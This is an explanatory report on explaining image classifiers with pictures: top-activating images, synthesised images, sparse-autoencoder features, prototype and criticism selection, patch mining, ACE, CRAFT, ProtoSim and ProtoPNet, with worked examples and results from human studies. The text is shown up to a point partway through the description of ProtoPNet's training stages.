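# Explaining vision models with prototypes, patches and distilled images, and putting those pictures into words

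## What is being explained, and with what kinds of picture

Image classifiers are programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "taxi" or "tabby cat". Their designers specify how a classifier learns but not what it learns, so researchers have to investigate what a trained classifier responds to. One family of methods uses pictures as explanations. A researcher may show real images that produce a strong response in the model, patches cropped from such images, images synthesised by an optimisation procedure, or a few artificial images that condense a whole training set. Someone then has to state in words what the pictures have in common, because the pictures alone don't identify which of their properties matter.

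The practice is about as old as modern deep learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of the field's modern period to 2014, when Zeiler and Fergus visualised the inner workings of AlexNet, an early and influential classifier. They found edges in its early layers and increasingly complex patterns in the deeper ones. At that time, researchers inspected the parts of a network by hand, one at a time. Current models are too large for that, and researchers have since automated much of the work.

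### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), uses the example of an image 32 pixels wide and 32 high. The classifier has to turn the image's 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers into ten scores, one per class.

It does so in layers, stages of computation that each take the numbers from the stage before and compute new ones. In a convolutional network, the dominant design for vision from about 2012 to 2020, a layer consists of filters. One filter in the lecture's example is a block of 5 × 5 × 3 weights. The network lays this block over a small region of the image, multiplies each of the 75 weights by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant. The result is a single number, which is large when the region resembles the pattern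 in the weights. Sliding the filter across the image gives 28 × 28 such numbers, which form a feature map, or channel. Six filters give six maps. The network sets negative values to zero and passes the maps to the next layer, where each filter combines all six.

Training adjusts the model's weights over many labelled images until the correct class tends to get the highest score. According to the textbook chapter *Learned Features*, the filters learned this way roughly progress from detecting edges and simple textures in the first layers to more complex textures and patterns in later layers, and then to objects or parts of objects in the last convolutional layers.

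An image classifier ends by computing a score for each class. Softmax converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. A class's probability can therefore change even when its score doesn't. If the only two classes are "taxi", with a score of 2, and "school bus", with a score of 1, the probability of "taxi" is 0.73. If the school-bus score falls to 0, the probability of "taxi" rises to 0.88, although its own score is still 2. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, liken the score to the evidence for a class and the probability to the likelihood of the class given the evidence. Explanations of a class usually target its score rather than its probability.

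Since 2021, transformers, a newer design, have largely displaced convolutional networks. A vision transformer divides the image into a grid of squares and passes a list of numbers for each square through its layers. The literature also calls these squares patches, although they cover the whole image and are not selected for importance. The two designs are alike for this report's purposes because both produce many intermediate numbers for each input image, and a researcher with access to the model can read any of them.

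### Units, activations and probe datasets

Most of the methods try to explain those intermediate numbers. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as a smaller part of a network that can have an independent meaning, and allows any function that takes an image and returns one number, the unit's activation. A single neuron qualifies, and so does a feature map once its grid is reduced to one value. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) notes that researchers often use the average or the maximum. The choice affects which images rank highest. If a 28 × 28 map holds a 10 at one position and zeros elsewhere, its maximum is 10 and its average is about 0.01. An image with one small, clear instance of the pattern therefore ranks high by the maximum and very low by the average.

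A unit can also be a direction, meaning a weighted sum of many neurons. Directions attract researchers because single neurons often lack a single meaning: in the classifier GoogLeNet, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. A popular remedy is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's list of activations *e* as a sum,

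*e* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ.

The *d*'s are fixed directions, usually more numerous than the entries in *e*, and almost all the *z*'s are zero for any one input. Each *z* serves as the activation of a new unit. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained such sparse autoencoders on the outputs of three vision models (DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP). They call the evidence on the new units' interpretability inconclusive. In their own experiments, the usual quality measures for these autoencoders did not correlate with one another.

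To find out what a unit responds to, researchers run a collection of images, called the probe dataset, through the model. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It defines a unit's activation distribution as the set of activations the unit produces over the whole probe dataset. Methods that show real images mostly use those with the highest activations.

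The probe dataset limits what anyone can find, since a horse detector will seem to detect something else in a collection without horses. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) kept the classifier and the automatic labelling method fixed and changed only the images, using either the ADE20k or the Pascal collection. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels. Neuron 239 was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. The two collections differ considerably in content, with dogs appearing in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset with a distribution close to that of the training data. This is sensible, but such a dataset repeats the coincidences of the training data. If nearly every taxi in training was yellow, nearly every taxi in the probe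 dataset will be too.

### One unit, one class, or a whole model

A photograph of a yellow taxi could be meant to explain one unit, the class "taxi", or the model or its training data as a whole.

The claim about a unit is the narrowest. It concerns one activation and by itself implies nothing about the model's answers. Ji and colleagues cite earlier work showing that networks contain redundant neurons, which contribute nothing to the decision. Even a perfect description of such a neuron would not explain why the model classified an image as "taxi".

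A class score is itself an activation, so every procedure for units also works for classes. But a typical picture of a taxi describes the data if it is chosen from the images that people labelled "taxi", and the model if it is chosen from the images with the highest taxi scores. The two kinds of picture agree only as far as the model has learned the class correctly. Some classifiers narrow this gap by design, because they compute the score by comparing the input with stored patches, called prototypes.

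No single picture covers a whole model. According to *Learned Features*, GoogLeNet has over 5,000 channels in nine convolutional layers, and showing each channel with a positive and a negative synthesised image and eight training images would take more than 50,000 pictures. Describing only how two models differ takes less material. In *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a system that states in words what distinguishes one large set of images from another. When they used it to compare two classifiers, its output showed that CLIP, a model that relates images to text, recognises writing inside images better than the more conventional ResNet. Dataset distillation works directly on the training data, learning a few synthetic images that train a new model nearly as well as the full set does.

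*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) divides explanations into those of a single sample, those of a category or concept, and "global" ones, which include explanations of individual neurons as well as entire models. This grouping makes sense for separating explanations that depend on a particular input from those that don't, but it is too coarse for judging a picture, because evidence about one neuron is weak evidence about a model that contains thousands.

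Heatmaps, also called saliency maps, show where the evidence for one prediction lies in one input image. The pictures discussed here instead represent patterns that recur across many inputs, and they need not contain any part of the image being explained.

### Selected and synthesised pictures

A unit has activation *f*(*x*) on an image *x*. A selected picture is one of the images in the probe dataset with the highest *f*(*x*). A synthesised picture is an image that maximises *f*(*x*) over all possible images.

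In selection, the researcher runs the probe dataset through the model, sorts the images by activation and keeps the top few. Ji and colleagues keep 20 per neuron, and Chiaburu and colleagues keep ten per unit. Cropping each image to the region where the feature map is highest produces patches. Synthesis uses calculus to work out which small change to each pixel would raise *f*(*x*). The procedure usually starts from random noise, makes those changes and repeats. Distilled images also come from optimisation, but the goal is to improve the performance of a model trained on them.

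Olah and colleagues stress one advantage of the wider search, which is that it separates what causes an activation from what merely occurs alongside the cause. *Learned Features* gives the example of a channel whose top photographs all show a dog with a tennis ball. The photographs leave open whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or both, whereas an optimiser should draw the ball only if it raises the activation. But most possible images look like nothing recognisable, and without constraints the search produces high-frequency noise that activates the unit strongly but is very hard for a person to learn from.

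Researchers therefore add constraints that push the result towards natural images, but each constraint removes some of the advantage of optimisation. Olah and colleagues arrange the methods along a spectrum, from unconstrained optimisation at one end to dataset examples at the other. Close to the dataset end, a model of what real images look like guides the synthesis. The pictures become photorealistic, but it is hard to tell which parts reflect the unit and which reflect that model.

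Olah and colleagues concede that selected pictures have another strength. A dataset contains images that activate a unit weakly or moderately as well as strongly, while optimisation generally yields one extreme example. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) is more critical of synthesis. It objects that synthesised images are abstract, can encode few patterns and can differ between two runs on the same neuron, and it holds that dataset examples help users more. It also accepts the standard objection to dataset examples, that they cannot show whether a neuron responds to planes in general or only to planes in the sky. Experiments with people are needed to settle which kind helps more, since a picture can represent the unit accurately and still mislead viewers.

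### From pictures to a tested description

Suppose the nine images that most strongly activate a unit all show yellow cars in car parks. The unit might respond to yellow, to cars, or to parked cars, and the nine images fit each reading equally well. The readings imply different responses to other images, such as a lemon, a red car on a motorway, or a row of grey cars outside a supermarket.

Because of this ambiguity, obtaining the pictures is only part of the job. The full sequence is:

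1. choose the target (a unit, a class, or a model or dataset);
2. obtain pictures of it;
3. describe in words what the pictures have in common;
4. test the description against the model;
5. test what people have understood.

Many studies don't fully check their explanations. Ji and colleagues object that earlier methods assume a description inferred from strongly activating images is correct. Chiaburu and colleagues object that studies of sparse autoencoders in vision often omit any check with human participants.

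Not every unit has a pattern worth describing, so choosing a target takes some care. For each neuron, Ji and colleagues divide the 99th percentile of its activations by the median. A high ratio means the neuron responds strongly to a few images and weakly to the rest. When the ratio is low, the "top" images barely stand out from ordinary ones, and any theme a viewer finds in them may be a coincidence.

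Oikarinen and colleagues insist that a description be tested on different images from those that suggested it, since otherwise it can fit its own examples and nothing else. Chiaburu and colleagues follow this rule by splitting the ten top images for each unit. A language model writes the description from five of them. The other five are mixed with five random images to test whether a language model that has only the description can predict the unit's activations.

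A test can also use new images generated for it. For the yellow cars, these would show yellow things that are not cars, and cars that are neither yellow nor parked. Ji and colleagues feed a candidate description to a text-to-image generator and measure how often the resulting images activate the neuron. For one neuron in the classifier ResNet-18, the top images had suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Images generated from the coat description had an activation rate of 0.98, compared with only 0.26 for the beard description. Without the test, the beard label would have seemed just as plausible. Such a mistake could do harm in medicine. Yan and colleagues imagine a chest X-ray model with a neuron that supposedly detects lung opacity but in fact responds to markings specific to one hospital, so that a clinician trusts a diagnosis for the wrong reason.

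A description can be true and still leave its reader unable to predict what the model will do with the next image, so people's understanding needs a separate test. In a forward prediction test, participants study the explanation and then predict the model's response to new images. In other experiments, researchers plant a trojan, a deliberate fault that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer whenever a trigger appears in the image, and measure whether people can identify the trigger from the explanatory pictures alone.

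## Selecting real images and patches

Selected pictures are real photographs, so viewers don't have to wonder whether an optimiser invented the details. But choosing a handful from thousands or millions is difficult. Every selection rule favours some images over others, which affects what viewers conclude.

### Covering a class with prototypes

One early approach summarises a set of labelled images without reference to a particular model. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification*, want every image to have a prototype of its own class within a distance ε and no prototype of another class within that distance. They also want as few prototypes as possible. Each prototype covers a ball of radius ε around itself.

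These aims conflict, and Bien and Tibshirani trade them off by minimising a cost:

cost = (images left uncovered) + (times a prototype of the wrong class covers an image) + *λ* × (number of prototypes).

They usually set *λ* to 1/*n* for *n* images, so that the number of prototypes only breaks ties. Finding the exact minimum is impractical for large collections, so they prefer a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the prototype that lowers the objective most and stops when no addition lowers it.

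Suppose six photographs of taxis lie at positions 0, 1, 2, 7, 8 and 15 on a line, and ε is 1.5. A prototype at 1 covers three photographs, more than any other, so the search adds it first. It then adds 7, which covers 7 and 8 (8 would work equally well). The photograph at 15 covers only itself, but adding it still lowers the objective by 1 − 1/6, so it becomes the third prototype. If there were also a photograph of a bus at 16, a taxi prototype at 15 would cover one taxi correctly and one bus wrongly. These effects cancel, so adding the prototype would raise the objective by *λ*, and the search leaves the taxi at 15 uncovered.

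Bien and Tibshirani ran the method on scans of 7,291 handwritten digits from US mail. It selected many more 0s than 1s, although the two were about equally common, because people write 0 in more ways. It included 7s with and without a serif and avoided 7s that looked like 1s. Avoiding ambiguous 7s is reasonable for a summary of the data, but someone investigating a classifier's mistakes may want to see them.

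The method uses only the distances between pairs of images, and the researcher decides how to measure them. Prototypes chosen using distances between pixels describe the data. The researcher can instead measure distances between a network's activations, so that two images are close if the network represents them similarly. The choice of prototypes then also depends on that network.

### Prototypes and criticisms

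Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* that typical examples are rarely enough to convey a complex collection. In a talk on the work, Kim and colleagues said that people over-generalise from such examples. Their method, MMD-critic, therefore selects prototypes and then adds "criticisms", images that the prototypes represent badly.

The method compares the selection with the whole dataset using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This requires a kernel *k*(*x*, *y*), a measure of how similar two images are. With the Gaussian kernel, *k* is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. For *n* images *x* and *m* selected images *z*,

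MMD² = (1/*n*²) Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) − (2/*nm*) Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) + (1/*m*²) Σ *k*(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ),

where each sum runs over all pairs. The first term doesn't depend on the selection. The middle term rewards prototypes that resemble many images in the dataset, and the last penalises prototypes that resemble one another. A greedy search adds the image that gives the lowest MMD² and repeats until it has the number of prototypes the researcher asked for.

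To find criticisms, the method computes a witness function for each remaining image:

*f*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *k*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) − (1/*m*) Σ *k*(*x*, *z*ⱼ).

This score is the image's average similarity to the dataset minus its average similarity to the prototypes. A score far from zero means the prototypes misrepresent how common such images are. The method picks images with large absolute scores as criticisms, and an extra term favours criticisms that differ from one another.

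The table shows this for the six taxis, without the bus, with two prototypes and one criticism. The kernel is exp(−*d*²), where *d* is the distance between two photographs. Neighbours one unit apart therefore have a similarity of 0.37.

| Position | MMD² as first prototype | MMD² as second prototype, after 1 | *f* once 1 and 7 are prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.767 | 0.393 | 0.047 |
| 1 | **0.650** | – | – |
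| 2 | 0.767 | 0.393 | 0.047 |
| 7 | 0.773 | **0.212** | – |
| 8 | 0.773 | 0.212 | 0.044 |
| 15 | 0.896 | 0.273 | **0.167** |

The search picks the photograph at 1 first because it has the most close neighbours. On its own, the photograph at 0 is slightly more representative than the one at 7, but it resembles the prototype already chosen, so the search picks 7 second. The criticism is the photograph at 15, which resembles neither prototype. If the researcher had asked for three prototypes, the search would have picked 15 as the third and lowered MMD² to 0.106. Whether an image is a criticism therefore depends on how many prototypes the researcher asks for.

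Jitkrittum's (2017) slides on *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, which share its title, give conditions under which the greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible score. One condition is that different images have very low similarity. For six images the limit is 1/273, and the similarities among the taxis at 0, 1 and 2 far exceed it, so the guarantee does not apply here. But checking all 15 pairs by hand shows that no pair scores higher than 1 and 7.

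Kim and colleagues also applied the method to photographs of dog breeds, using a neural network's representation of each image to compute similarity. For one breed, the criticisms included a black-and-white photograph and dogs in motion, and for another they included dogs in costumes. Pictures like these help when describing the group later because they rule out some descriptions. For example, colour can't define a group that includes a black-and-white photograph.

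In a pilot study, participants assigned each new photograph to one of six groups, such as red fox or kit fox. They were right 87.5% of the time when shown prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with randomly chosen images and 56% with a large set of raw images. They were fastest with prototypes alone, taking 1.04 minutes per question, compared with 1.37 when they also saw criticisms. But there were only four participants according to the paper, and three according to the slides of Kim's talk. Scores with prototypes alone had a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. The study makes it plausible that a few well-chosen images are better than a hundred unsorted ones, but it is too small to establish that criticisms help.

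### The images that most activate a unit

For a single unit, most researchers use the simpler rule of ranking the probe dataset by activation and showing the top few images, often marking the region where the unit responded most. To mark the region from a feature map, they usually enlarge the map to the size of the image and dim or crop out the areas with low values. If the top images are street scenes and the marked region is always a wheel, the viewer can discount the buildings.

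Unlike MMD-critic, this rule does not penalise redundancy. If the probe dataset contains twelve nearly identical photographs of one parked taxi, they may take all the top places and hide the unit's response to anything else. The rule also leaves out images that activate the unit weakly, which often help distinguish between two interpretations. For the unit whose top images all showed yellow cars, half the maximum activation on a lemon and none on a grey car would suggest that it responds to colour. More images of yellow cars could not show this, because they would fit either interpretation.

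Researchers tend to choose the number of images by convention, commonly between five and twenty. A small set is uniform and easy to name, but it may be misleadingly narrow. *Unsupervised Discovery of Mid-Level Discriminative Patches* (Singh, Gupta and Efros, 2012) limited its automatically formed groups of patches to five members because larger groups were much less uniform. However, a drop in uniformity further down the ranking may mean that the unit responds to more than the top images show. Random images, which Chiaburu and colleagues add when testing a description, mainly show what the unit does not respond to. Images from the middle of the ranking would be better for finding the limits of what it responds to, though a viewer would need to see the activation beside each one to interpret them.

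A unit can also activate strongly without mattering to the model's answer. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues instead select reference images by relevance, an estimate of how much the unit contributed to a particular class prediction. They also use relevance to find prototypes of a class. For each training image of the class, they list the relevance of every unit in a layer, then fit a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to these lists. The centre of each cluster represents one typical way the model recognises the class. A centre is a list of numbers that may not match any photograph, so they show the training image whose list is closest to it.

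These prototypes exposed faults in ImageNet and in what models had learned from it. Some prototypes for "tiger cat" showed tigers, and some for "passenger car", which in ImageNet means a railway carriage, showed buses. Others showed dogs with tennis balls and lynxes behind fences, revealing shortcuts the models had learned. Ranking images by a single unit's activation could easily miss such problems, since a mislabelled subgroup may involve a combination of units.

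### How the probe dataset changes the pictures

Ramaswamy and colleagues obtained different labels for the same neurons from ADE20k and Pascal, partly because the datasets contain different numbers of images of each object. ADE20k is nearly twice as large, but only about 100 of its images contain dogs, compared with roughly 1,200 in Pascal. If a neuron responds moderately to dogs, a dog therefore has about twelve times as many chances to appear among its top images in Pascal as in ADE20k.

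Only some of the disagreements were serious. Ramaswamy and colleagues list one neuron labelled "runway" with ADE20k and "airplane" with Pascal, and another labelled "plant" and "potted plant". In these cases the labels probably describe much the same photographs. But a third neuron was labelled "washer" with one dataset and "bicycle" with the other.

The problem extends to explanations of whole classes. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the class scores of a scene classifier as weighted sums of labelled objects. For an ice-hockey arena, the explanation from ADE20k used grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, while the one from Pascal used plaything and road. They also represented each of 32 objects as a direction among the network's activations, learning one direction from each dataset. The two directions for an object had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, where 1 means the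 same direction and 0 means unrelated, even though the directions detected their objects fairly well within their own datasets. A direction can evidently separate dogs from everything else in one dataset by using features that happen to accompany dogs there.

A practical check is to repeat the selection with a second probe dataset. If the same pattern appears, that is good evidence for it, provided the two datasets don't share the same coincidences.

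### Sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers have recently applied this ranking procedure to the units that sparse autoencoders create, usually called features. An autoencoder may produce thousands of features, too many for anyone to study the top images of each one closely. Researchers therefore look for ways to judge automatically whether a feature's images belong together.

*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses images that people have already annotated with attributes, and measures how many attributes a feature's top images share. The top images of feature 511 had all their annotated attributes in common, while those of feature 3067 did not. This method uses a count instead of a person's impression, but it can only count attributes that someone annotated. If the images share an unusual camera angle and the annotations cover only objects, the feature will look incoherent.

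*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) also relies on annotated concepts. It argues that measures of an autoencoder's internal structure carry over from language models to vision, but tests of what the features mean must be adapted to images. In text, each word can have its own activation. To get something comparable for images, Chiaburu and colleagues train their autoencoders on the squares of each image rather than on the whole image, and rank images by a feature's average activation over the squares. A language model then receives a caption and an activation, on a scale from 0 to 10, for each cell of a grid laid over the image. How fine the grid is strongly affects the descriptions.

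Studies disagree on whether the features are generally interpretable. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found them valid and interpretable, and used them to steer the output of an image generator. Chiaburu and colleagues are more sceptical. In their experiments, a language model's success at predicting a feature's activations from its description did not correlate with the established quality measures, including one based on how similar the feature's activating images are. Similarity among a feature's top images is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone can describe the feature accurately enough to predict its activations.

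Top images also don't show that the model uses the feature. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that even visually coherent ones may not establish any causal influence on the model's behaviour. Establishing that requires an intervention, such as changing the feature's activation and observing the output. The steering experiments are interventions of this kind, so they are stronger evidence than matching photographs, at least for the features involved.

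### Mining patches from image collections

Researchers often show patches because a whole photograph usually contains many things besides the pattern of interest. Methods for finding characteristic patches predate the current generation of networks. Singh and colleagues look for patches that occur often in a collection and rarely elsewhere.

Ordinary clustering does this badly. It needs a measure of similarity, and a general-purpose measure gives equal weight to every detail of a patch, including irrelevant ones. If a set of similar patches were already available, one could train a detector on it and learn which details matter, but finding such a set was the original problem. Singh and colleagues get around this by alternating between the two tasks:

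1. Split the collection into two halves, and do the same with 6,000 random photographs from the website Flickr, which represent the rest of the visual world.
2. Sample about 150 patches from each image in the first half of the collection. Describe each patch by the directions of its edges, cluster the patches into many small groups and discard groups with fewer than three members.
3. For each group, train a detector to distinguish its patches from those in the first half of the Flickr photographs.
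4. Run each detector on the second half of the collection. Its five strongest detections become the group's new members, and a detector with fewer than two detections is dropped.
5. Swap the halves and repeat from step 3 until the groups stop changing, usually after four or five rounds.

The swap in step 5 is essential because it runs each detector on new images, where it has to generalise. A detector run on its own training patches tends to find them again, so the group never improves.

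Singh and colleagues then rank the groups by the detector's confidence in its best matches and by the share of all its detections that fall in the collection rather than in the Flickr photographs. The top groups included horses' legs, horses' muzzles and plates. In an informal test, people looked at the ten best detections for each of the top 30 groups and judged 73% of these detections visually consistent with their group.

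*What Makes Paris Look like Paris?* (Doersch, Singh and colleagues, 2015) adapts the idea to find what distinguishes one city from others. It uses about 10,000 Google Street View images from each of twelve cities. The algorithm samples 25,000 patches from Paris and, for each one, finds the 20 most similar patches in the whole database. It keeps the roughly 1,000 candidates whose matches come mostly from Paris and improves them by repeatedly training detectors, as in the earlier method.

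The training corrects matches based on the wrong part of a patch. One candidate patch contained a Paris street sign and, at its edge, the vertical line where a façade ended. The initial matching found many other vertical lines, because these are common everywhere. Training against the other eleven cities shifted the weight to the sign, which was the only part specific to Paris. The final patches showed balconies, windows with railings, lamp posts and street signs. The Eiffel Tower was not selected because it appears in too few images.

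Doersch and colleagues tested 22 people who had been to Paris, though not necessarily to Prague. Each person saw 100 patches and judged which of the two cities each came from. They correctly identified the city for 78.5% of the selected patches and 58.1% of randomly sampled ones, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The selected patches therefore carry information that people can use. The test doesn't show whether people could describe that information, since someone may recognise a Parisian balcony without being able to describe it.

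A patch may also be distinctive for an uninteresting reason. For American cities the method found fewer elements, and some of them were car brands or road tunnels. These are real differences between the sets of photographs, but most people wouldn't consider them part of the look of a city.

### Concepts from clustered and factorised crops

The patch-mining methods describe collections of images. To describe a trained classifier, researchers compare patches by the activations they produce inside it. The resulting groups are usually called concepts. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced a method of this type called ACE, which works on one class at a time:

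1. Take about 50 images of the class and divide each into segments at three levels of detail, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per image.
2. Enlarge every segment to the classifier's input size, run it through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Cluster the segments by these activations and remove those that lie far from the centre of their cluster.
4. Score each cluster's importance as the share of class images whose class score would rise if their activations moved slightly towards the cluster's.

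For police vans, the important clusters included tyres and the police logo, while asphalt was unimportant although it appeared in almost every image. For basketball, players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 basketball training images they inspected. As a more direct test, they pasted segments from a class's four most important clusters at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of 100 classes, the classifier assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class. For those classes at least, the segments are usually enough for a correct classification, and their arrangement hardly matters.

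The thirty people who took part in the tests of ACE agreed almost perfectly on which images belonged together, but less on what those images had in common. When they had to find the odd one out among six images, they were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. They could also tell four segments of one concept from four random segments 95.6% of the time. But when they had to describe a concept in one word, on average only 56% chose the most frequent word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

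*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) tries to fix several technical weaknesses in ACE. ACE fills the area around each segment with a uniform value, which may itself affect the activations. It also assigns each segment to exactly one cluster, although a segment may contain two relevant things. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020) had already replaced clustering with factorisation, but it worked on separate positions in the image. Fel and colleagues object that it therefore treated grass at the top and bottom of an image as different concepts.

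CRAFT uses rectangular crops, which need no filling. It takes them from images that the model assigned to the class, whether or not the model was right. The activations of *n* crops form a table *A* with one row per crop. CRAFT approximates this table as a product,

*A* ≈ *UW*ᵀ,

in which no entry is negative. Each column of *W* is a concept, a direction among the activations, and each row of *U* states how much of every concept one crop contains. Suppose that a crop of a saw blade has activations (2, 0), a crop of a tree trunk has (0, 3), and a crop showing both has (2, 3). With the concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1), the third crop contains two units of "blade" and three of "trunk", whereas clustering would have to put it in one group or the other. To illustrate a concept, CRAFT shows the crops with the highest entries in its column of *U*.

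If a concept looks like a mixture, CRAFT can split it by taking the 10% of crops that contain it most and factorising their activations in an earlier layer. To estimate each concept's importance, CRAFT randomly weakens the concepts in *U*, passes the altered activations through the rest of the network and measures how much of the variation in the output each concept causes. In one example, a classifier labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". CRAFT attributed the mistake mainly to two concepts, which Fel and colleagues call "dirt" and "ski pants". People clearing snow often wear ski pants, which the astronaut's suit resembled.

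Fel and colleagues tested whether splitting concepts makes them more coherent. Participants saw five crops and had to pick the one that came from a different concept of the same class. After splitting, the success rate rose from 61% to 67% among 37 laypeople and from 70% to 75% among 36 machine-learning experts, though the experts' gain was not statistically significant.

They also ran a forward prediction test on three tasks: telling huskies from wolves with a biased classifier, classifying leaves, and telling kit foxes from red foxes. The table gives participants' accuracy at predicting the model's answers, divided by the accuracy of people who saw no explanation. A score above 1 means the explanation helped.

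| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best heatmap method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, crops only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, crops and heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT's crops helped more than ACE's segments on every task. The crops alone were about as useful as the best heatmap on the first two tasks, and the clear gain for huskies and wolves came from combining crops with heatmaps that located each concept in the image. No method helped on the fox task, and people who saw concepts did worse than people who saw no explanation. That task involved complex model failures, where an explanation would be most valuable.

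*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also acknowledges that the concepts are not unique, because the same table of activations can have more than one valid factorisation, and that the method needs many images of the class. It suggests describing the groups of crops with image captioning, since text might help people understand them.

### Comparing datasets with learned prototypes

Selected images can also explain how two datasets differ, for instance when a classifier's new inputs no longer resemble its training data. Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024), in *What is different between these datasets?*, note that most earlier work only detects such shifts, and that people need to know what has changed before they can respond. Some of their tools learn prototypes using each example's dataset as its label, which allows explanations such as "dataset B has fewer examples that look like this". They apply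 the approach to mammograms from different patient populations, among other data.

van Noord (2023), in *Prototype-based Dataset Comparison*, argues that summarising each dataset separately is not enough. A summary lists only the most prominent patterns, so if people are missing from it, there may still be people in the data. His method, ProtoSim, learns one set of prototypes from both datasets together. It borrows the idea of prototypes inside a network from classifiers such as ProtoPNet but uses no class labels.

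A vision transformer represents an image as one list of numbers for each square of the image and one for the whole image. ProtoSim adds a layer to the end of the transformer that replaces each list with the most similar of 8,192 learned lists, called prototypes. Training adjusts the prototypes so that the network can still match different crops of the same image. Van Noord then counts how often each prototype occurs in each dataset, and treats a prototype as specific to a dataset if more than 95% of its occurrences are there.

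Van Noord compared ImageNet with PASS, a collection of about 1.4 million images designed as a people-free replacement for ImageNet. As expected, prototypes showing people occurred almost entirely in ImageNet. The few exceptions led him to images of people that PASS should have excluded, including one of a man photographed from behind with a beach ball. PASS also contained many more landscapes, while ImageNet concentrated on objects, so the two differ in more than the presence of people. The underlying network had been trained on ImageNet, which may influence the prototypes, although he saw no sign of this.

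Van Noord criticises earlier patch-based methods because the features they use to compare patches largely determine what a group represents, and those features themselves need explaining. ProtoSim still has some of this difficulty, because a prototype is a list of numbers and someone has to look at the images assigned to it and work out what they share. Van Noord calls this a "mandatory manual inference step". Maps of where the prototype occurs in each image make this step easier when the prototype stands for an object, such as a basket or a brass instrument. But one of his prototypes grouped images with motion blur and another grouped images with a shallow depth of field, so a viewer who looks only for a common object will not find one.

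## Classifiers that compare patches with stored prototypes

Some researchers build classifiers that use patches to reach their decisions, whereas photographs and crops that a researcher selects after training play no part in the classifier's calculations. Such a classifier stores patches from its training images and scores a new image by how closely parts of it match the stored patches. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet (short for "prototypical part network"), in *This Looks Like That*. They compare it to how an ornithologist might identify a clay-coloured sparrow, by pointing out that its head and wing bars look like those of a typical one.

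### How ProtoPNet works

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet mainly on CUB-200-2011, a collection of nearly 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species. A convolutional network divides each photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 cells and describes each cell with a list of at least 128 numbers. ProtoPNet also stores ten prototypes per species, each a list of the same length. Training requires a species label for each photograph, but no marks showing where the bird's head or wings are.

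To compare a cell with a prototype, ProtoPNet subtracts one list from the other entry by entry, squares the differences and adds them up. This gives the squared distance *d*², which it converts into a similarity:

similarity = log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + *ε*)).

The small constant *ε* keeps the score finite when the two lists are identical. If *ε* is 0.0001, the similarity is about 9.2 for *d*² = 0, 2.4 for *d*² = 0.1 and 0.7 for *d*² = 1. One exact match therefore counts for almost as much as four matches at *d*² = 0.1.

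For each prototype, ProtoPNet computes 49 similarities, one per cell, and keeps only the highest. The score for a class is a weighted sum of these 2,000 highest similarities. In one example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.5 to a stored head of that species and 4.4 to a stored wing. With weights of 1, these two matches would add 10.9 to the species' score.

Training has three stages:

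1. Adjust the network and the prototypes together. Besides penalising wrong answers, the training objective pulls at least one cell of each image towards a prototype of its own class and pushes its cells away from the prototypes of other classes.
2. Replace each prototype with the nearest list from any training image of its class. This step, called projection, ties every prototype to one cell of one photograph.
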